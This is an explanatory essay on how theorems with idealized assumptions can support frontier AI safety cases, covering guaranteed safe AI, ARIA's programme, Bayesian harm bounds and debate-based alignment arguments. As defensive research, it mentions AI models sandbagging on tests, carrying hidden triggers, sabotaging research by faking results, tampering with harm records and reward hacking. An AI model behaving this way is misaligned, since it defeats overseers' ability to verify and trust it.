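# What role provable bounds under idealized assumptions should play in AI safety cases

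## Safety cases and the kinds of theorem offered for them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, military aircraft and self-driving cars. Since 2024, AI developers, governments and academics have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence in early AI safety cases comes from testing. Some researchers want to add a theorem proving that a model's failure rate stays below a stated figure under listed conditions. These conditions are usually idealized, and nobody believes they hold exactly for a deployed model. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such a theorem.

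Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence and split it into four components. The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. Their imaginary system is a trillion-parameter model open to anyone with a free online account, and the scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling. Once actual gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers and expert consultations. The argument explains why that evidence is relevant and sufficient to show that the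 system meets the objective within the scope.

Buhl and colleagues presume a system is unsafe until its developer argues convincingly otherwise. They also want the safety case to be about outcomes, so a developer who shows only that the design follows a standard, or that the testing used the latest techniques, hasn't yet made one.

### The notation

Safety engineers have standard ways of laying out these arguments. One is Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had in their safety cases by 2014. Another, simpler to show in text, is claims, arguments, evidence. A single step might look like this:

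- Claim: This model cannot give a beginner enough help to make a biological weapon.
- Argument: A beginner needs help with several hard steps, and a model that fails at those steps under determined prompting will also fail real users.
- Evidence: Results of tests on each step, the test scripts, and a report by outside specialists who tried to get the help out of the model.

A full case combines many such steps, with the claims at one level supporting a larger claim above. Reviewers then look for defeaters, stated reasons why a step might fail. Here, the model may have recognized the test and underperformed on purpose, or the specialists may have given up sooner than a patient attacker would.

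People tend to skimp on the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework on AI and cyberattacks in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This omission matters particularly for theorems because they mainly contribute to the argument, by giving a reason to move from some facts about a model to a conclusion about its behavior. The developer still needs evidence for those facts.

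### Where safety cases come from, and who has promised them

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transportation, developers had traditionally assured safety by following specific rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules did not push developers to assess their own systems comprehensively, and the safety case spread as an alternative. The defense, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicle industries adopted it later. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly think they do, but critics worry about false assurance because an adequate case is hard to write and review.

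AI companies came to safety cases through their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for handling severe risks. A safety case covers one system and must justify the policy and show that the developer followed it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

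Of the three leading American developers, Google has made the most explicit commitment to safety cases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one for any model that reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which the model could pose severe risk without safeguards. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before any external release and, for models that could automate AI research, also before high-risk internal use. Google's ways of judging safeguards include threat modeling, empirical testing and "other sources of information", so a theorem could be used as evidence but is not required.

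Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, setting out the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and how the company had mitigated them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It rewrote the policy that month. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each danger threshold, but Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to meeting that standard itself. It promises to require such an argument, and to delay development if necessary,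 when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic published the first Risk Report in February 2026, and its content closely resembles that of a safety case.

OpenAI has gone furthest on when safety documentation is due. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

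### Arguing from the absence of faults

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In established practice, engineers maintain a safety case from development through decommissioning. They identify hazards, design out the ones they can, reduce the rest, and record why they accept what remains. In the AI literature, a developer typically finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Bird-strike testing is only one step in the argument for an engine's safety. For AI, the equivalent decisions would include early choices about training data and methods to limit what a model can learn about weapons.

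This criticism fits some of the AI work better than the rest. Buhl and colleagues allow for safety cases that a developer starts before building a system and keeps updating, although their main example is deployment. OpenAI's guidelines concern training itself. Google assesses models at various points in development and may revise a safety case after release. But it requires the case only once a model has reached a critical capability level, and its conditions on deployment safeguards do not apply to further development. Google can therefore train a model to a dangerous level of capability before it has to write a safety case, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues object to.

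The criticism by Feakins and colleagues implies, though they do not say so, that a theorem about a training method has more in common with traditional assurance than another round of testing does. Such a theorem is an argument from design because it gives a reason, before any testing, why the finished model should behave in a certain way. However, they expect formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much more modest programs.

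Long (2026), a doctoral student in the same York community, is more doubtful about the engineering tradition itself. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long agrees that assurance should cover the whole life of a system. Engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, and they usually assure the system only for stated conditions and intended use. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply these methods to a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the basic theory of goal-directed systems.

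Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues more bluntly in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover says that companies under commercial pressure would therefore fill their safety cases with unprincipled judgments and continue development with a stamp of approval.

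Proof is appealing because a theorem seems to offer a principled basis for bounding risk that testing does not provide. Nobody can establish a risk of one in ten million per year by running a system and counting disasters. Capability tests provide only indirect evidence about that risk, and the evidence weakens once a model is clearly capable of harm.

### The form of a provable bound

The theorems at issue share a general form:

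*If A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ all hold, then the failure rate is at most ε.*

Each *A* is an assumption about the model, its training or its users. The failure rate is the share of cases, drawn from a stated population, in which the system does a stated bad thing. The ceiling on that rate is ε, and a bound with ε = 1 is vacuous because no failure rate exceeds 100%. Some results give an asymptotic guarantee instead of a fixed ceiling. This is a proof that a training process meets its specification if it gets enough resources, such as good data, training time and model capacity.

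A theorem could mislead even if its bound ε exactly matches the claim a developer wants to make, for example that a chat model gives dangerous instructions in at most one request in a million.

The proof might be wrong, since long proofs contain mistakes and human reviewers miss some of them. This is the easiest of the three problems to address, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, can nearly eliminate it. A person still has to understand what the theorem states, and a checker doesn't help with the two problems that follow.

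If the assumptions are false of the real system, the theorem is still true, but it describes a different system. The difference between the two systems is the assumption gap. For example, suppose *A₂* requires users' requests to resemble the training data. One group of people who deliberately write strange requests is enough to violate it, and the theorem then puts no limit on the failure rate. Even a small violation of an assumption can make the bound badly wrong, so a developer who argues that *A₂* is nearly true also has to show, with a further proof or an experiment, that the bound still roughly holds.

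Safety cases commonly include assumptions. Buhl and colleagues list them under scope, and their buffer for a year of progress is one example. A developer can check that kind of assumption at release and notice when it stops holding. But people know or suspect from the start that an idealized assumption is false. For example, a safety case valid only for networks with infinitely many neurons would cover no model that anyone has built.

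Finally, the theorem might prove the wrong property. It may bound the average failure rate over ordinary requests, while the safety objective concerns the worst output a determined attacker can extract. Or "failure" may mean a low score from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human ratings, which is not the same as harm to a person. The objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns events that kill 1,000 people. A theorem about a network's outputs does not establish whether those outputs lead to deaths, so the safety case also needs a non-mathematical argument connecting the two.

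### Three idealized settings

Much of the debate turns on false assumptions, and three mathematical settings come up repeatedly.

The infinite-width limit is the behavior a network approaches as the number of neurons in each layer grows toward infinity. In this limit, random differences between individual neurons average out, which makes the mathematics manageable. Real networks are wide but finite, and how closely they follow the limit depends on how they are set up and trained.

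The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how far a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the NTK stays almost constant, so the network behaves like a linear model. A well-known theorem shows that infinitely wide networks of a certain kind are in this regime. The kernel regime excludes feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially during training.

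A language model's policy is the rule by which it assigns a probability to each possible response. In a log-linear policy, that probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, so training can change only the weights. Some bounds on learning from human preferences assume a log-linear policy, but developers normally let a real model's features change during training.

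Proofs in the kernel and log-linear settings both assume that a model's internal representations stay roughly fixed. That assumption is awkward for safety, because one of the main worries about advanced models is what they come to represent and pursue as a result of training.

In its 2024 research plans, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected safety cases to combine empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments with failed attempts to break the system and evidence about the organization deploying it. AISI also noted that advocates of asymptotic and formal proofs consider them necessary for sufficient safety, but that most frontier developers do not use them and it is unclear whether they can scale to frontier models. There are three broad views on theorems with idealized assumptions.

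On one view, guarantees should carry the safety case, because for sufficiently dangerous systems nothing short of proof can justify enough confidence.

On another, a theorem should be one part of the argument, next to experiments that probe its assumptions and tests of the finished model.

The most skeptical view is that idealized theory should guide what researchers build and test, but should not count as assurance for a system that breaks the theory's assumptions.

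## The view that guarantees should carry the safety case

People who hold this view usually start from the rigorous certification that other dangerous technologies, such as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, have to pass. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems as dangerous as these should face standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, they want the developer to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety, and they doubt that tests alone can justify that confidence.

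### What tests leave open

In the usual safety test, as Dalrymple (2024) describes it in *Safeguarded AI*, an evaluator runs a model on a finite set of prompts, estimates how often its answers are unsafe, and approves release if the rate is below some *p*%. An unsafe answer proves that the model has a problem, but a clean result is weak evidence about prompts outside the set. Users can also build the model into larger programs that call it many times, which creates far more situations than anyone has tested. Expert attackers can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but they can't try everything either. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

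More tests would not fully solve this, because any conclusion from them assumes that deployment will resemble the tests. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while traffic stays the same. As human drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. With a capable AI, the assumption can fail in worse ways. Attackers may keep trying for longer than the testers did, the model may recognize that it is being tested, and someone may have planted a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

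The same paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, but theory lets engineers calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before building it.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a safety case whose quantitative guarantee comes from experiments, theory or both. But for AI models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and for anything more capable, they expect strong enough guarantees to require a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in.

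### The three components

They call their approach guaranteed safe AI. Suppose a developer wants to put an AI in control of an electricity grid.

The developer first needs a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. In an example from Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Ideally, society would choose such limits through collective deliberation.

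The next component is a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings and connects a proof about outputs to actual harm. For the grid, the world model would cover power lines, demand, weather and the people who use electricity. Nobody can predict people precisely, so the model may list a range of possible behaviors for each person, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

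Finally, a verifier checks the AI against the specification within the world model and issues a proof or a numerical bound that others can audit. Both the controller and the AI that searches for the proof can remain black boxes. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. Supporters therefore expect AI progress to reduce the expert labor required, which has traditionally been large even for proofs of simple software properties.

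Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | None | Level 4: formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | A complete account of everything humans might want |
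| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Ordinary testing occupies levels 1 to 5 of the verifier scale. The paper counts guarantees as strong from level 8, where a developer can calculate how much of the space a finite search has covered. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

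The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a risk target of one in ten million per year. To support that target, a system that takes 1,000 steps a year would need a world model with an error rate of about one in ten billion per step. The real risk may be much lower than this worst case, because most modeling errors won't hurt anyone. But the developer can't get ε from the proof and has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

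Some critics think the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This second reply is weaker, because people may not be able to understand and audit an accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model has to cover human behavior.

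### Self-driving cars and "modulo assumptions"

Driving is a good test of the approach because engineers can define a crash in terms of positions and speeds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, specifies what a car must do to avoid causing one. Near a pedestrian, for example, the car must be able to accelerate for its full response time, then brake, and still stay at least 50 centimeters away. For a pedestrian standing *d* meters ahead, this works out as:

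*vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b ≤ d − 0.5*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* its acceleration during that time and *b* its braking rate. At 10 m/s, with a half-second response time, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the car must stay about 16 meters from the pedestrian. If wet leaves cut the braking rate to 3 m/s², it needs about 26 meters. A car that keeps to 16 meters will then hit the pedestrian, even though the proof is correct.

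In 2024, AI safety researchers argued online about what RSS proves. A supporter wrote that if other cars obeyed the law, a car following the rules would have accidents only if its sensors were wrong. Critics replied that roads can be slippery, that software can misread a road's layout, and that pedestrians don't follow formal rules. The supporter narrowed the claim to accidents the car causes and added conditions, such as no pedestrian jumping out where the car can't avoid them. The participants settled on a more accurate name, provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning safety that follows if the listed assumptions hold. One of them suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the list.

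Engineers can reduce what a guarantee has to assume in several ways. They can prove an assumption, for instance that the car's operating system won't crash. They can weaken one, for instance by measuring how slippery the road is instead of assuming that it's dry. They can also add redundancy. If two sensors each miss an object at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million. But independence is then another assumption, and it could fail if fog blinds both sensors at once.

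A self-driving car can also check an assumption while on the road. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, monitors detect conditions outside the world model, and a backup system with a more modest specification and weaker assumptions then takes over.

The share of remaining risk that comes from situations where an assumption fails would be a better measure of progress than the number of assumptions. The single assumption that "pedestrians behave reasonably", for example, may exclude more real crashes than all the hardware assumptions together.

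### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice described here is a British one. In February 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, published the thesis for a programme under Dalrymple's direction. Its aim was a guarantee of this form:

*For every starting condition C in an infinite family I, the AI behaves unsafely with probability at most p%.*

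ARIA's bound would have to hold under each condition separately, so it is much stronger than a passing evaluation result with the same *p*. An evaluation estimates an average over the chosen prompts, which can hide a condition where the system nearly always fails.

Dalrymple planned to obtain such guarantees with a "gatekeeper". Frontier models would help experts write the world model and specification, with people reviewing every change. Other models would search for proofs that a controller met the specification, and further training would make the controller easier to verify. The controller would go into use only if a trusted checker accepted the proof. Dalrymple's programme hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, and eventually to persuade the world to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

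The plan soon became less strict. In a later edition of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) widened the machine learning work to verification levels 7 to 9, which allowed estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation. Level 7 is just below the point where Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin.

ARIA made a bigger change in November 2025, when it canceled the machine learning track shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modeling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers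 has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann still hopes to certify AI controllers for physical systems, and neither reason for the change was that guarantees had proved impossible. But the canceled track was supposed to show that a learned controller could have verified safety bounds and still outperform uncertified ones. The programme ends in late 2027, and its first applications will be in software, which requires a far simpler world model than a society using advanced AI does.

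### A bound on the probability of harm

When people can't write a world model by hand, an AI might learn one from data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to bound the risk of an action when nobody knows which model is right. If several theories of the world fit the data and one of them is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them is never below the true risk. The theorem applies this idea to a long list of theories, ignoring those that the data have made too implausible.

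Each theory assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe. The system starts with a prior, which gives each theory a weight before any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. Here *w(τ)* is the posterior weight of theory *τ*, *h(τ)* is the probability of harm from a proposed action if *τ* is true, and *τ\** is the true theory.

The simpler version of the result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The system finds the theory *τ′* with the largest product *w(τ)h(τ)*, which is both plausible and pessimistic. By that choice, *w(τ′)h(τ′)* is at least *w(τ\*)h(τ\*)*, and so:

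*h(τ\*) ≤ h(τ′) × w(τ′) / w(τ\*)*

With enough data, the true theory gets the largest weight. The fraction is then at most 1, and *h(τ′)* is an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem does not give the amount of data this takes.

An AI that acts in the world changes what it later observes, so independence is unrealistic. The second version drops it. The system ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the total weight of all theories ranked at or above it. Let *p* be the prior weight of the true theory and *δ* an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Then:

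*If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every time is at most the highest risk that any kept theory assigns to it.*

The proof uses the fact that 1/*w(τ\*)* does not rise on average if the true theory generates the data. This quantity starts at 1/*p*, and by a standard result about such processes, the chance that it ever exceeds 1/(*δp*) is at most *δ*. So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's weight never falls below *δp*, which is more than *α*. Since the weights add up to 1, the true theory then always stays on the list, and the most pessimistic theory on the list is at least as pessimistic as the true one.

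Unlike test results, a provable bound can hold for every action at once, even if the future looks nothing like the past. To use such a bound, a developer has to defend several assumptions.

**The true theory has nonzero prior weight.** This is plausible if the list includes every possible computer program, but no real system can search such a list. On a shorter list, every theory is probably false. In the simpler version, the posterior then settles on the theories that best predict the data overall, which could still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. The developer also needs to know roughly how large *p* is to choose *α*. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write down a theory, a true theory of 1,000 bits starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the system has to keep almost any theory the data haven't ruled out.

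The guarantee assumes an exact posterior, which is usually intractable to compute, so a real network could only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, and worry that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. One proposal is to use GFlowNets, which are networks trained to sample theories in proportion to their posterior weight. But AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a list of research problems, notes that there is no known efficient way to check how close a trained GFlowNet is to that goal. A developer could therefore approximately satisfy the assumption without being able to show it.

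For each proposed action, the system searches the list for the most pessimistic theory. The paper predicts that approximating the list will be much harder than approximating the posterior.

**"Harm" means what people intend.** As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about *recorded* harm. With a small enough *α*, both will probably stay on the list. The system could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

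A small network could come close to meeting all four in a toy problem, where the theories are few enough to enumerate. Bengio and colleagues tested such a problem without a network. An agent chose among ten slot machine arms for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, including the true one, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee required *α* below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, values of *α* near zero made the system reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Larger values allowed more reward, but the system then usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

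*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses this overcaution with a different Bayesian agent, which hands control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually catches up with the best mentor's, and that its own choices won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. But the agent uses a universal prior, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

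### Whether Scientist AI has shortened the list

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit, under the name Scientist AI. The system is meant to predict what will happen without having goals of its own, and to check the actions of other systems. In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "now very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented the latest theory as a "formal safety case".

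That theory is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated that the Earth is flat". Training rewards it for approaching the Bayesian posterior and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm.

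The new theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

*P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R*

The authors group all possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that *R* is tiny because a disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards consequences, so it should not directly favor dangerous Predictors.

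The safety bound covers Predictors at every level of training error, so it no longer needs an exact posterior, which was the assumption a real network was least able to meet. But the theory still requires a correct model of the world to be among the possibilities. The argument for this assumption is that language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific model. The separate argument for the Predictor's accuracy still assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior with enough training and that it interprets statements as people intend them. Developers could partly test the second assumption with paraphrases and translations.

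The bound also leaves out important risks, including mistakes from too little data or computation, misuse, malicious prompts, and agents built on top of the Predictor. It does not apply to today's frontier models either, because the design does not start from a pretrained language model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds this limitation typical of attempts at safety by design, most of which either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that differ greatly from how developers train leading models.

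By the "modulo assumptions" measure, this is limited progress. It replaces an assumption that was almost certainly false with two quantities that might be small. Nobody has estimated either quantity for a real system, and doing so by sampling would be hard. If only one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, a researcher could train thousands without seeing a dangerous one.

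## The view that a theorem should be one part of the argument

The UK's AI Security Institute also wants theorems in safety cases, but as one kind of evidence among several. Its alignment team argued in a May 2025 research agenda that tests of current models may be too weak to show that a much more capable model is safe, and that full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. Pfau (2025) described a middle ground in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the team's plans. Researchers would first prove that a training method produces a safe model once training has converged, meaning that further training would change the model little. They would then collect evidence that a particular model's training did converge.

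The proof in this plan is an asymptotic guarantee, so it holds only if training gets enough resources. Because the proof concerns the training objective, it can cover questions that nobody knows how to answer, where a test would have no answer key. But it doesn't establish that a real training run had enough resources, and it usually allows a small error rate, ε. The team therefore wants to combine it with tests of the model's behavior and studies of its internals.

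AISI's first target is honesty. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous.

### A safety case built on debate

The most detailed example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025). They describe it as the first sketch whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. They also say that current techniques are not good enough to turn it into a strong argument.

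Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large software change and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to which version of a library the company uses. A person can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code, and the system that was right gets the reward.

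Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacenter. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate, both before and during deployment. It also puts each paper through several debates and uses the paper only if it passes them all.

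The safety case makes four key claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could earn much more by playing differently.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small share ε′ of the time.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

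Each claim rests on several others, with different kinds of support:

| Claim | What has to be true | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models of realistic size can play the equilibrium | Proof |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Measurement: rewards have leveled off and outputs look reasonable |
| 1 | Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Proof, but about a simpler kind of game |
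| 1 | Training would miss the equilibrium mainly because the model held back | Left blank |
| 1 | The model did not hold back | Measurement, with methods that nobody has yet |
| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate would | Proof |
| 2 | The structure of an exhaustive debate leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| 2 | Human judges, and the models that imitate them, make few systematic errors | Measurement: trial debates and tests of the judge models |
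| 2 | Small errors in the debate do not change the answer | Left blank |
| 3 | Continued training keeps the error rate down | Checks that the company has set up the training properly |
| 4 | Sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions | Expert threat modeling |
| 4 | The agent cannot take *Z* bad actions in one run | Calculation from the error rate |

Proofs support parts of the first two claims but no part of the last two. The third row shows an assumption gap. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that algorithms can efficiently find an equilibrium in a tabular game, which is one small enough to list every strategy and its payoff in a table. They acknowledge that their own game is not tabular and call the evidence weak. These algorithms take longer as the table grows, and in debate training a strategy is a complete setting of a network's weights, so the table would be far too large to build. Convergence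 proofs for very wide networks might be better evidence, if their assumptions hold for real models.

Buhl and colleagues left the first blank because their belief that holding back is the main danger is "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck in a poor equilibrium for ordinary reasons. The second blank concerns stability, a condition in the theorem described below. Marking the gaps is good practice because it lets a reviewer see which steps the theorems don't cover.

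The exhaustive debate in claim 2 is a hypothetical process, too long to run in practice, that would follow every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about each one. People can't check the agent's answers directly, so the proof in the sketch compares them with the answers of this process, which ought to find the truth but might not always do so. Experienced researchers know some things from having seen many examples, and they may be unable to defend them step by step. A debater could also use a word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss this.

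The sketch assumes that judges' random mistakes will average out during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that this can fail. They argue that earlier theory mostly studied how debaters should play when they already know how the judge decides, and ignored how they would learn this. In their model, the debaters get one verdict per question and never see the correct answer. Suppose the best learner would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. In some cases, *k* wrong verdicts then force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes in the long run.

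Lechner and colleagues constructed these worst cases for abstract learners, and a real network might do better. But in one very simple example, where every question has the same answer and the judge errs at random, an average of *k* wrong verdicts still causes at least 1.5*k* wrong answers. The assumption about random mistakes therefore needs its own evidence.

Experiments could provide some of the rest of the argument. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a way to stop models from exploiting flaws in feedback from other AI systems. It leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, to future work, although debate would be most valuable there.

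### The prover-estimator theorem

Two of the proofs in the table were supposed to come from a new form of debate. In older forms, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But to show which one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

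Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and the estimator says how likely the answer is to be right. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim that the estimator seems to have misjudged, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
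4. They repeat these steps for the chosen subclaim. After *d* rounds, a human judgment settles the last one.

The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying whether the estimator's figures are too high or too low. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an estimator that deliberately gives false figures early loses more at the end than it gained.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides a flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gets very little reward.

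Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the theorem in terms of how fragile an argument is. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most some small amount changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρ* times that amount. If a conclusion needs a majority of 99 studies and two-thirds support it, *ρ* is about 4. If the conclusion needs all 99 to be right, *ρ* is 99, because a single error would overturn it.

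The theorem has two halves. In the corrected version, completeness says that an honest prover does well if it knows the answers to all the subclaims and its arguments are stable:

*honest prover's average reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does*

Soundness says that for every prover there is an estimator that limits what the prover can earn through wrong answers:

*prover's average reward ≤ (share of questions answered correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η*

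The designer can make *η* as small as they like, but a smaller *η* requires a larger estimator. Together, the two halves make honesty the prover's best strategy. If each condition for completeness fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, a prover close enough to equilibrium answers less than a fraction 5ε of questions wrongly.

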